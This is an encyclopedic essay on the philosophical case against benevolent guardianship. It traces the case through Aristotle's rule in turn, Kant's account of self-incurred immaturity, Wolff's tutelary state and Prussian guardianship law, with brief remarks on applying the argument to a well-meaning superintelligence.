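# Kant, Humboldt and Bildung as Roots of the Case against Benevolent Guardianship

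## What the argument against a benevolent guardian says

The case against benevolent guardianship is an objection in political philosophy to rule by someone wise and kind. Guardianship is a standing arrangement in which a guardian decides for others, for their good, on matters they could decide for themselves. The objection applies even to a guardian who governs well, whereas most complaints about such rulers are that they misjudge what people need or that power corrupts them. Defenders of the objection hold that people under a guardian never form their own judgement and character, or that they lose decisions that were theirs to make.

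The objection has three main sources. Aristotle (384–322 BC) described in his *Politics* a citizen who rules and is ruled in turn. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) discussed why so many adults leave their thinking to guardians in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). In 1793 he attacked rulers who treat their subjects as children. Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835) wrote about the limits of the state in 1791 and 1792. Liberty Matters' *Humboldt, the State, and Human Potential* recounts that he was then 24, had left a minor post at a Berlin court and had seen Paris in 1789. He argued that state provision weakens Bildung, the formation of a person's powers into an individual whole through that person's own activity. The full text was not published until 1851.

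### The puzzle

Anyone who argues against a benevolent guardian has to explain what is wrong with obeying a ruler who knows better than we do what would make our lives go well, and who wants them to go well. They cannot point to bad decisions, because we are assuming the ruler makes good ones. We already defer to better judges in smaller matters, as when a patient takes what the doctor prescribes or a ship's passenger leaves the steering to the crew. If deferring gets better results, insisting on our own judgement seems to give those up and gain nothing.

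That assumption never quite holds for human rulers, so a critic can always point to their ignorance or their vices. This objection is much weaker against a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every intellectual task. Great ability does not guarantee good will, so the puzzle needs a second assumption, that the superintelligence also means well. If it has both the ability and the good will, the critic has to object to what guardianship does to the people under it, or to what it takes from them.

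### Two arguments, and a cabinetmaker

The capacity argument is that guardianship is bad because it stunts the powers of the governed. It has four premises.

1. Exercise: people's powers of judgement and character grow only by use.
2. Displacement: a guardian removes the occasions on which people would use those powers.
3. Value: the growth of those powers is a main part of the human good.
4. Weight: what the guardian supplies does not make up for the loss of that growth.

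Conclusion: guardianship leaves people worse off, even when the guardian decides well.

The premises are of different kinds. The exercise premise is a claim about how people develop, so observation could in principle support or undermine it. The displacement premise depends on how much the guardian decides and what is left for everyone else to do. The value premise is a form of perfectionism, the view that developing human capacities is good in itself. *Freedom and Perfection*, Moggach's history of German political thought from Leibniz to Marx, defines perfectionism more strongly, as the view that this development is also the highest good. The capacity argument needs it to be only a main part of the good. But the argument does need the weight premise, because a guardian may supply health, safety and a decent income, and someone could agree that guardianship stunts people and that this is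 a real loss, yet still think the benefits outweigh it.

The argument from right holds that some decisions belong to the person whose life they shape. A guardian who makes such a decision for someone wrongs that person, even if the decision turns out well and the person's abilities don't suffer.

A guardian might place a thirty-year-old woman with a cabinetmaker when, left to herself, she would have kept an inn. The guardian has studied her carefully and is right about her. She has a gift for the work, comes to enjoy it, and earns more than she would have from the inn. On the capacity argument, the problem is that she did not exercise her own judgement. To choose a trade, she would have had to take stock of what she could do, ask people who knew the business, and perhaps live with a mistake for a few years. Because she did none of this, she will be no readier for the next large decision.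 On the right argument, the problem is that the guardian made a choice that was hers to make, and her success as a cabinetmaker does not change that.

Either complaint can apply without the other. Suppose the guardian settles her trade but leaves her so many other hard decisions that her judgement grows as fully as it would have done anyway. The capacity complaint then disappears, but the complaint about right remains. Now suppose she has no guardian but chooses to pay an adviser and does whatever he says, about her trade and everything else. Her judgement may weaken as much as it would under a guardian, even though nobody has taken a choice from her. A guardian could meet the capacity complaint by giving her practice in making decisions, but could meet the complaint about right only by handing back the decision about her trade.

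### The minor and the guardian in law

In eighteenth-century Germany, people commonly and legally chose a trade for someone else if that person was a child. Kant took his vocabulary from this branch of law. His word Unmündigkeit, which translators render as immaturity, minority or tutelage, was a legal term for the condition of a person who could not act alone in law and for whom a Vormund, or guardian, acted instead. A nineteenth-century German dictionary on the website of the Berlin-Brandenburg academy of sciences (BBAW) defines a Vormund as someone with the legal task of protecting and representing a person who cannot legally represent himself, most often a child whose father has died.

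In *Kant on Enlightenment*, Proops connects *Vormund* (guardian) with *Mund* (mouth), which makes the guardian the ward's mouthpiece. Wiktionary instead traces *Vormund* to *munt*, an older word for hand or protection, and treats the link with "mouth" as a later reinterpretation. LegIT, a database of vernacular words in early Germanic law codes, gives *munt* the same older sense, so the link with "mouth" is probably a folk etymology. It still fits, because a guardian both protected the ward and spoke for him.

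In 1704 the Elector of Mainz issued rules for such guardians to Erfurt's guardianship office, in the *Instruction vor Dero Vormundschafftsambt zu Erffurth*. Anyone who lent a ward money to squander without the guardian's knowledge lost the money, even if the ward had signed a bond. Guardians had to present accounts every year. When wards had grown up and asked for their property, the guardian had fourteen days to hand it over. Adults could come under the same rules if they were out of their minds, feeble-minded or spendthrift. Prussia had its own ordinance, the *Vormundschaffts Ordnung* of 1718.

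The Elector was surprisingly careful about the choice of a trade. A guardian who thought a ward unfit for study and wanted to apprentice him to a craft first had to bring the child in person before the office. The officials then examined his abilities and inclination, including whether he liked the trade. Prussian law on fathers and sons was similar. Under the code of 1794, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *General Law Code for the Prussian States, Part II.2*, a father decided on his son's future occupation but had to give first consideration to the boy's talents and inclinations. The son had to obey until after his fourteenth year. If he still refused then, a court consulted relatives and teachers and examined both sides' arguments. So the law made some room even for a child's own view, and a Prussian boy of fifteen had more say in his occupation than the woman at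 the cabinetmaker's has at thirty.

Adult women, as well as children, could be treated as legally immature. Proops points out that a grown woman in Kant's Prussia, whatever her abilities, could defend her legal rights only through a representative, normally her husband or father. Kant called this representative her "curator", a Roman term. According to LSJ's *Vormundschaft*, Latin uses tutela for guardianship over someone still unmündig and cura for guardianship over someone past that stage. Austria's civil code still distinguishes the stages, reserving the word unmündig for children under fourteen although minority lasts until eighteen (JUSLINE's *§ 21 ABGB*).

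In the capacity argument, the important feature of guardianship is that one mind substitutes for another. Stader (2025), in *Unmündigkeit*, a book on Kant's concept, treats guardianship as a relation in which one person's use of their powers replaces another's, which everyone needs for a time while growing up. The Erfurt rules limited how long this substitution lasted and required an office to check the guardian's books in the meantime. Calling a king the father of his country does not by itself provide either safeguard, because his subjects do not come of age on a fixed date and no office examines his accounts.

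### Wolff's state and Frederick's Prussia

Kant and Humboldt were arguing against a benevolent ruler. The theory behind such a ruler came from Christian Wolff (1679–1754), whose system dominated German philosophy before Kant. Wolff held that natural law obliges people to perfect themselves in body, mind and spirit, and that they enter civil society because they cannot reliably do this alone. The state must therefore actively promote its members' happiness, which, as Moggach explains, covers both their material needs and their higher intellectual and spiritual aspirations.

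The programme included decent food and housing, education, clean air and water, and the care of forests, according to Moggach (2008), a conference paper also called *Freedom and Perfection*. Wolff did not think people could organise all this by themselves, because he expected uncoordinated efforts to fail or backfire. His state was made up of households, each under a master, and its ruler had a paternal power over subjects like the master's power at home. Subjects kept certain rights, but only so far as these served perfection, and no one could invoke a right against a measure that promoted the general happiness.

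Historians disagree about how tightly Wolff's state would have controlled its subjects. Moggach contrasts Diethelm Klippel, who thinks the social contract in this tradition amounted to a complete surrender of rights, with Jürgen Backhaus, who finds in Wolff an early version of subsidiarity, the principle that the state should step in only where families and localities cannot manage. On either reading, Wolff's state is what German writers around 1775 called tutelary, as distinct from despotic or republican. The English word comes from the Latin *tutela*, meaning guardianship.

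Wolff was himself a perfectionist and would largely have accepted the value premise. He and Humboldt disagree about whether a ruler can develop other people's powers by arranging their lives for them. Moggach places Humboldt among the followers of Kant who kept perfection as the goal but understood it as a growing capacity for free self-direction, which leaves a ruler far less to do. On Moggach's account, Kant also opposed Wolff, but on the ground that prescribing how people should seek their well-being infringes their right to determine themselves.

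Under enlightened absolutism, a monarch used undivided power for reform and his subjects' welfare. Frederick II of Prussia, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, was the model. He eased censorship at the start of his reign and tolerated religious differences. Schmidt (2012), in *Kant and the Politics of Enlightenment*, notes that he was less tolerant of political dissent, and the dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing called Prussia "the most enslaved land in Europe". Kant judged Frederick more kindly, praising him for leaving his subjects free in matters of conscience and letting them argue about whatever they liked so long as they obeyed.

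The Prussian code of 1794 shows how far official care could reach into private life. It had about 19,000 paragraphs, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten*, and many dealt with small details. One required a healthy mother to breastfeed her child, and the next let the father decide for how long.

When Frederick died in August 1786, his nephew Frederick William II took the throne. The new king leaned towards Christian mysticism and trusted an adviser, Johann Christoph Woellner, who had already written him a treatise on the importance of Christian faith for the Prussian state. Woellner became minister on 3 July 1788 and issued his Religious Edict six days later. Clergy could believe whatever they wished privately, but their teaching had to follow the Bible and the official confessions of their church, or they would be dismissed.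 A second edict, in December, required authors to submit writings on religion to a censorship commission.

The Religious Edict may not have been guardianship in the strict sense. A guardian decides for people's own good, and according to Schmidt, the main assumption behind the edict was that customary faith would secure public order. Still, under the edict the state decided what congregations would hear about their own salvation. Kant had written four years earlier that a monarch should leave people to themselves on that subject.

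The Religious Edict met strong resistance. Five of the six clerical members of the Lutheran Upper Consistory, the church's governing board, resigned in September 1789, and enforcement faltered because most of the censors came from the same enlightened circle that had opposed the edict. The edict still affected philosophers. In October 1794 Kant received a royal letter that accused him of using philosophy to disparage Christianity and threatened him with "unpleasant measures", and he promised to stop writing and teaching on religion. When Humboldt submitted his manuscript on the limits of the state to the Berlin censors, one refused permission and the other approved it with reservations.

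## Aristotle: the citizen who rules and is ruled in turn

Wolff gave the ruler of a state the kind of power that a master has at home. Aristotle had attacked this comparison about two thousand years earlier, at the start of the first book of *Politics*. He thought that the kind of rule depends on who the ruler and the subjects are, not on how many subjects there are. He therefore disagreed with people who believed that a slave-owner, the head of a household and a king differ only in how many people they rule, as if a large household were the same as a small state.

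### Masters, fathers and statesmen

According to Aristotle, a master rules slaves mainly for his own benefit. He takes some care of them, but only because he would have nobody to rule if they died. The head of a household rules his wife and children for their good, or for the good of the whole family. Aristotle compares him to a doctor or a trainer, whose skill serves the patient or the athlete and helps the doctor or trainer only when he needs it himself. Political rule, which Benjamin Jowett's English translation calls "constitutional" rule, is rule over free and equal people, who normally take turns ruling.

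For Aristotle, a statesman differs from a king in ruling his equals, so good intentions alone do not make rule political. A father has good intentions, but Aristotle calls his rule over his children royal, because it rests on love and the respect due to age. He likewise says that a king with power over everything does for a city what the head of a household does at home. Such a king is a guardian, since he makes decisions on his subjects' behalf and for their good. Aristotle counts kingship among the sound constitutions because a king aims at the common interest, and he counts tyranny among the perverted ones because a tyrant aims at his own.

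### Who counts as a citizen

In Book III, chapter 1 of the Politics, Aristotle defines a citizen in the full sense as someone who shares in the administration of justice and in office. He first rejects residence as the criterion, because resident foreigners and slaves also live in the city. He also rejects the right to sue in its courts, because a treaty can give that right to outsiders. Children and old men are citizens only with a qualification, since children have not come of age and the city has released the old from their duties.

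Aristotle uses "office" broadly, to include serving on a jury and sitting in the assembly, because he thinks it ridiculous to deny that people govern when they hold the power. He admits that his definition of a citizen suits democracies best. In Sparta, for instance, particular magistrates judged the lawsuits. So he loosens the definition to cover anyone with the power to take part in deliberating or judging. Poddighe, in *Aristotle on Citizenship as Sharing (Koinōnein) in the Political Community*, argues that "ruling" in Aristotle refers primarily to this joint deliberation and judgement. On that reading, a man who never becomes a general can still rule for most of his life, in court and in the assembly.

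In III.13 Aristotle also defines a citizen as someone who "shares in governing and being governed". He had only free native-born men in mind, and would have kept labourers out of the best city. Still, his definition counts against the view that a good king takes nothing from his subjects. Under it, a grown man who can never deliberate or judge has about the same civic standing as a child, except that the child will come of age.

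### What a person learns by ruling

In III.4 Aristotle asks whether a good citizen is also a good man, and at first answers that a good citizen need not be one. The rower, pilot and lookout on a ship are good at different jobs and share only the aim of a safe voyage. Citizens likewise share the aim of preserving their constitution. Constitutions differ, so what makes a good citizen in one city may not do so in another, but a good man is good by a single, complete virtue.

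Aristotle then looks for a case in which the virtue of a good man and that of a good citizen coincide, and finds one in the good ruler, who has to be wise as well as good. This seems to leave out subjects, but people also praise someone who knows both how to rule and how to obey, and among free equals the same person has to do both. According to Aristotle, one learns to rule equals by obeying, as a future cavalry general learns by serving under a cavalry general. A future infantry general also learns by commanding a company and a regiment. A good citizen has to be able both to rule and to obey as a free man would.

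Ruler and subject both need courage, temperance and justice, though in somewhat different forms. Practical wisdom, the developed ability to judge well what to do, belongs only to the ruler, while the subject needs only true opinion. Aristotle compares the subject to a flute maker and the ruler to a flute player. He doesn't explain the comparison, but presumably the maker can produce an excellent flute by following the player's instructions and will have correct beliefs about where the holes go, while the player understands why they go there because he uses the instrument.

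The woman whose guardian placed her with a cabinetmaker has true opinion in this sense. She rightly believes that the trade suits her, but she could not have worked this out herself.

Aristotle never sets out an argument against permanent rule in these terms, but one follows from what he says:

1. A completely good person has practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom is peculiar to people who rule.
3. People acquire abilities of this sort by practising them.

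Conclusion: people who never rule do not acquire practical wisdom, and so never become completely good.

The first two steps come from III.4, and the third is a general principle of Aristotle's ethics. Lockwood (2006), in *The Best Regime of Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, quotes him as saying that we become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave acts, and that lawgivers make citizens good by training their habits. This principle applies the exercise premise of the capacity argument to virtue.

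The second step is less secure than it looks, because when Aristotle says that practical wisdom is peculiar to the ruler, he might mean only that rulers need it and subjects do not. A subject could then have it without using it, like a doctor with no patients. Vander Waerdt, in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, takes the stronger view that the good citizen attains practical wisdom, and becomes a good man, through the activity of ruling. This fits the end of III.5, where Aristotle says that the good citizen and the good man are the same only in the statesman and in people who "have or may have" the conduct of public affairs, alone or with others. The words "or may have" cover a citizen who is out of office this year but eligible for it, but not someone whom the constitution permanently excludes.

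Aristotle complicates the flute comparison in III.11, where he defends giving ordinary people a say in electing and examining magistrates. He answers the objection that only experts can judge experts by pointing out that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and a dinner guest judges the food better than the cook. In this comparison, the governed are the users and the rulers are the makers. Aristotle also says that each member of the multitude has a share of virtue and practical wisdom, so he does not always think of subjects as having only true opinion. But the people he defends take part in judging, so the chapter gives no reason to expect the same ability in people who never do.

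The conclusion is serious because Aristotle takes happiness to be the realisation and perfect exercise of virtue, a definition he repeats in Book VII. Anyone who cannot become completely good therefore misses part of happiness. Aristotle does not infer from this value premise that the state should do less. He says in III.9 that a state which only prevents people from wronging one another is a mere alliance, and that a true state takes care of its citizens' virtue. His remedy for permanent rule is for the citizens to share the work of government.

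This argument is narrower than the capacity argument in that Aristotle is talking about public affairs, which his absolute king controls. A man under such a king would presumably still run his own household and make private decisions, which would give him some practice in judgement. A guardian who also chose people's trades would take away more than Aristotle's king does.

### Why equals should take turns

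Aristotle also has an argument for taking turns in office which does not depend on what people learn. In III.10 he says that offices are honours, so if the same people always hold them, everyone else goes without honour. Giving all power to the one best man would leave even more people without honour. In III.16 he reports the argument that people who are equal by nature have the same natural right and worth, so it is just for each of them to obey as well as rule. In the next chapter he himself concludes that where people are alike and equal, it is neither expedient nor just for one man to be lord of all, and that even a good man should not be lord over good men.

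This case is about justice, but its complaint differs from the one in the argument from right. The woman at the cabinetmaker's can complain that the guardian made a choice about her own life, whereas Aristotle's citizen complains that someone else has taken his share of a common task. A guardian who governed the city alone but left every private choice to the individual would wrong the citizen but not the woman.

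The case rests on the premise that the citizens are equal and alike. Aristotle says in I.12 that citizens rule by turns because the idea of a constitutional state implies that their natures are equal. His general principle is that justice gives equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals. Among equally skilled flute-players, the better-born should not get better flutes, but someone who plays far better than the rest should get the best flute even if he is ugly and of low birth. Riesbeck explains in *Aristotle on Political Community* that Aristotle distributes office by people's ability to contribute to the city, and thinks that justice and political virtue contribute most. The principle that requires equals to take turns would therefore require them to stop if one person were good enough.

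Someone who claims the right to rule alone has to be better than all the other citizens put together, not just better than each of them. Aristotle argues in III.11 that a crowd of ordinary people can judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many people contribute can be better than a dinner at one person's expense. Riesbeck thinks the variety of the contributions matters as well as their number, since different people notice different parts of a common problem. Aristotle says his argument does not apply to every crowd, because some are too degraded.

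The turns may also be long. In the best city of Book VII the young obey and their elders govern, and Aristotle remarks that nobody resents obeying if he expects to govern when he reaches the right age. Erfurt's wards were in a similar position because they knew their guardian's authority would end.

### A god among men

Aristotle does allow for someone good enough to rule permanently. In III.13 he imagines a person whose virtue and political capacity are beyond comparison with those of all the other citizens, and who would be like "a God among men". Laws are for people who are equal in birth and capacity, so no law could apply to him, and he would be a law himself. Anyone who tried to legislate for him would probably get the answer that the lions gave in a fable by Antisthenes. When the hares demanded equality, the lions replied, in Vander Waerdt's version, "where are your claws and teeth?"

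Greek cities sometimes ostracized outstanding men, banishing them for a time. Aristotle sees some political justice in this when a man stands out for his wealth, his strength or the number of his friends. But he does not think the best city could banish someone for outstanding virtue. The citizens could not rule such a man either, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus and dividing up his offices. The only alternative left is for everyone to obey him gladly as king for life. In III.17 Aristotle says again that it would be wrong to kill or exile this man or to make him take his turn as a subject, and that people should obey him "not in turn, but always".

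He returns to the idea in VII.14, because he can't plan the citizens' education until he knows whether rulers and subjects will change places. He says it would clearly be better for one group to rule and the other to serve once and for all if the rulers surpassed the rest as much as gods and heroes are supposed to surpass mankind, first in body and then in mind, and if their superiority was undisputed and plain to their subjects. But he thinks there are no such people, so the citizens must take turns ruling and being ruled. The explorer Scylax had reported kings of this kind in India, but the kings Aristotle knew of were not noticeably superior to their subjects.

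A defender of rule by a superintelligence who appeals to this exception has to show that the superintelligence meets several conditions. The ruler must be superior in virtue, not only in intelligence, and must also have the capacity to act on that virtue, as Aristotle adds in VII.3. The subjects must be able to see that the ruler is superior. In Book I Aristotle also says that a king, though naturally superior to his subjects, should be of the same kin or kind, as a father is with his son.

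The people who obey this king need not be incompetent. Riesbeck points out that a multitude can lose its claim to rule either because its members are too corrupt to govern well or only because someone else would govern much better than they would, though they are perfectly able to govern. The subjects of the god among men lose their claim for the second reason. Unlike legal wards, they are adults who could manage their affairs well enough without him.

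### The paradox of monarchy

Aristotle's case from justice depended on the citizens being equals, so it no longer applies once they have such a man among them, but his argument from practical wisdom still applies. A subject who never rules gets no practice at ruling, however much better the king may be at it. So if III.4 is right, the subjects of even the best possible king will lack practical wisdom and never be completely good. Aristotle would then be recommending a government that prevents its citizens from living the best life, although he thinks government exists for the sake of that life.

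Scholars call this conflict and some related ones the paradox of monarchy. They have discussed it for more than a century, according to Riesbeck (2012) in *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, the dissertation on which his book is based. In one version, which Poddighe traces to the editor W. L. Newman in 1892, the king is the only citizen, because a citizen is someone who shares in office and only the king holds office. Lockwood (2021), in a review of Riesbeck's *Aristotle on Political Community*, distinguishes the normative problem that excluding everyone else seems unjust from the conceptual problem that a city under one man's unlimited decisions hardly seems to have a constitution.

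Buekenhout (2019), in *Catching the Wren*, a dissertation on Aristotle and one-man rule, rejects the explanation that these passages are a courtesy to the kings of Macedon, with whom Aristotle had close ties. Buekenhout argues that Aristotle probably thought of the later Macedonian kings as rulers of the Persian type, and wanted Alexander to lead the Greeks as a general and not as a master. The absolute king would then not be a portrait of Alexander. Buekenhout also notes that the idea appears in five separate passages, which would be surprising if it were a passing compliment.

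Buekenhout suggests that Aristotle meant kingly rule to be different from political rule, not primarily better than it. This would explain why kingship fits so badly with what Aristotle says about citizens. But in VII.14 Aristotle says that permanent rule by godlike people would be better, so we still need to know how it could be better for the people who obey.

### Vander Waerdt: the king gives his subjects leisure

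Vander Waerdt denies that the subjects lose by the arrangement. In his view, the purpose of Aristotle's best city is a life of leisured culture, which Aristotle calls philosophy in a broad sense and which includes music, poetry and the arts. Without an outstanding king, the citizens have to share the work of politics, taking turns to look after one another's interests. If a king takes over this work, they are free for that higher life, and they become better citizens and human beings than they would by governing themselves.

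Vander Waerdt has to explain why such spirited people would put up with a permanent ruler, since Aristotle criticises Plato for expecting warlike citizens to do so. He answers that their musical education redirects their ambition from office towards culture. He also has to explain why the king would accept a life of work. Plato's philosophers have to be compelled to rule because they would rather do philosophy, but Vander Waerdt's king has a heroic sort of virtue and finds his happiness in doing great things for the city.

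Aristotle does rank leisure above business in VII.14, as he ranks peace above war. In the next chapter he says that people need philosophy for their leisure, and those who live in abundance need it most. In VII.3 he counts thinking for its own sake as a form of action, so a person can lead an active life without governing anyone. Vander Waerdt can also explain why Aristotle treats taking turns at ruling in VII.14 as a fallback for when there are no godlike rulers.

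Other passages in the same book are harder for him. In VII.9 Aristotle bars citizens from farming because they need leisure "both for the development of virtue and the performance of political duties". If leisure is partly for the sake of politics, a king who relieves people of politics removes one of their reasons for needing it. In VII.13 Aristotle says that all the citizens of his best city share in its government, and gives this as the reason for asking how each of them becomes virtuous. He also doesn't mention the subjects' leisure in III.13 or III.17, where he defends the king's rule mainly by saying what would be unjust to a man of such virtue.

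Another difficulty is that culture and practical wisdom are different. In VII.14 Aristotle divides reason into practical and speculative parts. Years of music and poetry might develop taste and understanding without giving anyone the ability to judge what a city should do. Vander Waerdt concedes that under his solution ruler and ruled no longer have the same virtue. In terms of the capacity argument, he can grant that people develop practical wisdom only by ruling and that the king prevents this. But he rejects the weight premise, because he thinks the leisure the king provides is worth more than the practical wisdom his subjects go without.

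That exchange is attractive only if most subjects can enjoy the higher good. Lockwood (2006) thinks the exchange works in the *Politics*, where philosophy means a culture open to citizens generally. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also ranks kingship first but describes philosophy as contemplation that very few people can achieve, so most of that king's subjects would give up politics and get nothing comparable in return.

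### Riesbeck: the subjects still share in rule

Riesbeck questions whether a king's subjects stop ruling. His dissertation describes Aristotelian kingship as an arrangement in which free citizens willingly give one man supreme authority "without themselves ceasing to share in rule". His book translates Aristotle's word *pambasileia* as "total kingship", because the more usual "absolute kingship" might suggest that nobody else takes part. According to *Aristotle on Political Community*, a 2017 review of the book in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, his solution is that citizens can share in rule to different degrees. Citizens under a king do not make the most general decisions of law and policy, but they consent to his rule and help to carry it out.

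There is some support for this in III.16. Aristotle writes that one man cannot easily oversee many things, so he will have to appoint subordinates, and that kings already make colleagues of their friends, who serve as their many eyes, ears, hands and feet. But Aristotle is setting out the case against monarchy at this point. He then says that friendship implies equality, so a king who thinks his friends should rule ought to let them rule equally with him. And in VII.14 he says of the godlike rulers that one class should rule and the other serve, which leaves little room for sharing rule.

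Poddighe objects to the idea that citizenship comes in degrees. On this view, Aristotle thinks people either belong to the political community, by deliberating and judging, or do not. Aristotle sometimes calls a king's subjects citizens, but without these functions they are not citizens in the proper sense. The main passage where he does so, in III.14, is also about kings who rule according to law, so we can learn little from it about a king who is above the law. The *Bryn Mawr* reviewer worries that if carrying out someone else's policy counts as ruling, citizenship may turn into rule-following, and doubts that Aristotle had anything like the modern idea of consent.

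Consent would not give the ruled practical wisdom in any case, because someone who agrees to obey and then obeys is still in the position of Aristotle's flute-maker. Riesbeck may not see this as a problem. According to Lockwood's review, he holds that Aristotle does not consider political participation a necessary part of human well-being. The *Bryn Mawr* review adds that he treats participation as a requirement of justice instead. If Riesbeck is right, Aristotle supports the capacity argument less strongly than he appears to in III.4. But since happiness is the perfect exercise of virtue, Riesbeck would have to explain how people can be fully happy without the one virtue that Aristotle reserves for rulers.

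Carrying out policy is more promising, because it can involve real decisions. Aristotle's infantry general learned partly by commanding a company and a regiment under someone else's orders. A subject who governs a district for the king, and settles cases his instructions do not cover, might develop practical wisdom in the same way. How much he develops will depend on how much the king leaves to him. Aristotle expects a king to leave some things to other people because one man cannot attend to everything, but this is a fact about human rulers.

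## Kant in 1784: immaturity and the guardians who keep people in it

Aristotle's subjects lack practical wisdom because their city's constitution keeps them out of office. In *What Is Enlightenment?* Kant was more interested in adults of sound mind who let others think for them, mostly because it was easier, though no law stopped them from thinking for themselves. He wanted to know why so few of them ever went back to doing their own thinking.

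The question in Kant's title came from a footnote by Johann Friedrich Zöllner, a Berlin clergyman. In a defense of religious marriage published in the *Berlinische Monatsschrift* in December 1783, Zöllner remarked that people ought to find out what enlightenment was before they began enlightening anyone. He belonged to the Wednesday Society, a secret club of at most twenty-four writers, civil servants, clergymen and doctors. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom*, a study of the debate, describes a lecture that Frederick II's physician, J. K. W. Möhsen, wrote for the club. Möhsen asked why the public had made so little progress in more than forty years of relative freedom to think and publish. He also recalled a 1778 prize competition, held at Frederick's direction, on whether it is useful to deceive the common people. The judges had divided the prize between an essay for deception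 and one against it.

According to the same study, most of the club thought of enlightenment as replacing errors with truths, and expected educated men like themselves to decide which truths the public could safely have. Moses Mendelssohn thought that a friend of virtue should sometimes leave a prejudice unchallenged. Kant objected to that kind of authority over other people's thinking, even when the people who held it taught the truth. His examples of guardians are a book, a pastor and a doctor, and the club's members included prominent authors, pastors and doctors. On this reading, people who learn the right doctrines from such men have only exchanged one set of guardians for another.

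### The definition

Kant defines enlightenment as "man's emergence from his self-incurred immaturity". "Emergence" translates *Ausgang*, literally "exit". Proops, in *Kant on Enlightenment*, takes the word to mean the process of leaving immaturity, not the condition people reach at the end, because Kant says he lives in an age of enlightenment but not in an enlightened age. Schulting, in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation*, dislikes the translation "emergence" because it loses the sense that people must leave immaturity themselves.

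Kant's *Beantwortung der Frage* defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. The German word for this inability is *Unvermögen*, a lack of power, so immature people cannot use their understanding unguided, or at least not yet, though it may be perfectly sound. In his later lectures on anthropology, Kant tells of a scholar, deep in his books, whose servant screamed that a room was on fire. The scholar replied that such things were his wife's concern.

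Proops finds two forms of immaturity in Kant's images. Some people let others think for them and adopt the conclusions, as a toddler in a wheeled baby-walker gets about without really walking. Others do think, but let somebody else steer them, like a child in leading-strings, the straps Prussian adults held from behind to guide a small child.

For Kant, immaturity is self-incurred when it comes from a lack of resolution and courage rather than a lack of understanding. Schmidt (1992) points out in *What Enlightenment Was* that this must have sounded odd to Kant's first readers, since the law did not blame wards for being wards. Kant's word *selbstverschuldet* contains *Schuld*, which means both guilt and debt, and Proops thinks "culpably self-imposed" would be the most exact translation. Children are immature through no fault of their own, so by Kant's definition they are neither enlightened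 nor unenlightened.

Kant's motto for enlightenment is *Sapere aude*, "dare to be wise", a phrase from the Roman poet Horace. Followers of Christian Wolff in Berlin had put it on a medal in 1736. Schmidt explains that they took it to mean that one should accept or reject nothing without a sufficient reason. Kant translates it as an instruction to have the courage to use your *own* understanding. The word "own" isn't in the Latin, and adding it means that someone could hold only well-founded beliefs and still be immature, if a wise teacher had supplied them all.

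### The cycle

Kant describes the way people stay immature in two packed paragraphs, and the steps fit together as a cycle.

1. Thinking for oneself is tiresome and a little frightening. Many adults who could do it would rather pay someone else to.
2. Their laziness and timidity make it easy for others to set themselves up as guardians, who "kindly" take over the work of supervision.
3. The guardians keep their charges in leading-strings and show them the dangers of walking alone.
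4. The charges get no practice. Immaturity becomes almost second nature to them, and they even grow fond of it.
5. They are now "really incapable for the time being" of using their own understanding. If they did throw off the formulas they live by, they would hesitate to jump the narrowest ditch.

The fifth step leads back to the first, because people who have become bad at judging have more reason to find it tiresome and frightening. The guardian can also defend himself by pointing to his charges' real incompetence and saying that they need him, and an observer who saw them only at this stage would have to agree. But their incompetence is poor evidence that they needed him to begin with, because guardianship would make even capable people incompetent.

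Kant asserts the capacity argument's displacement premise in the third step and its exercise premise in the fourth. He supports both with a comparison to learning to walk. He says the danger of walking alone is not so great, since people would learn after a few falls, but one fall is usually enough to frighten them off trying again. The comparison makes the exercise premise plausible, but it also makes learning look safer and quicker than it sometimes is. A child who falls knows at once that something went wrong and gets up with a bruise, but misjudging a medicine can be fatal, and someone who misjudges a trade may need years to find out. When mistakes are so harmful or so hard to detect, a guardian's warnings may be true.

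Kant's guardians are hardly benevolent. He uses "kindly" sarcastically, and compares their charges to domesticated animals that the guardians have first made stupid. A sincere guardian would drop the scare stories in the third step, and perhaps the leading-strings too. But the other steps don't depend on bad motives. People find it comfortable to have somebody think for them, and presumably more so the better and kinder he is. If they then stop thinking for themselves, they lose the ability, whatever he intended. So a well-meaning guardian would have to counter the attraction of his help by sometimes refusing it.

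### Whose fault is it?

Kant says that people are immature through their own laziness and cowardice, but a page later he says that a man in this condition cannot use his understanding because the guardians never let him try. These claims are hard to reconcile, because we don't usually blame people for lacking a skill that others kept them from practising, and a timidity that guardians have carefully taught looks more like an injury than a vice. Gradirovsky raises the same difficulty in *Dare to Know, or the Gospel According to Kant*, asking whether the real cause of immaturity might be unjust institutions, as many Enlightenment thinkers believed.

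Kant's friend Johann Georg Hamann (1730–1788) saw almost immediately that Kant, a professor telling everyone to think for themselves, was offering them guidance. He joked about this in a letter of 18 December 1784 to Christian Jacob Kraus, who had sent him the essay. Green (1999), in *Hamann's letter to Kraus*, translates the opening, in which Hamann calls Kant "our Plato" and says he will gladly submit to Kant's guardianship, with a grain of salt.

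Hamann then turns the accusation against the guardian. Weiß (1993), in *Aufklärung über Arbeit*, prints the main passage in German. Hamann asks what the wrongly accused ward is guilty of, and answers that the fault lies in the blindness of his guardian, who pretends to see and must therefore bear all the guilt. He also asks how a speculator in a nightcap behind the stove can reproach people with cowardice when their guardian has a large, well-disciplined army to vouch for his infallibility. Hamann takes the army from the end of Kant's essay, where Kant praises Frederick for having one. He concludes by adapting Kant's definition to put the guilt on the guardian, writing that true enlightenment is the immature person's emergence from a self-incurred *guardianship*.

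In Kant's defense, Proops suggests that Kant regards the immature person as the principal cause of immaturity and the guardian as a partial one, because without laziness and cowardice people would not be docile enough for guardians to exploit. But the same reasoning could make the guardians the principal cause, since without them the laziness might have passed after a few falls. Hamann's army is also a problem for this defense, because someone who keeps quiet in front of soldiers may be prudent rather than docile.

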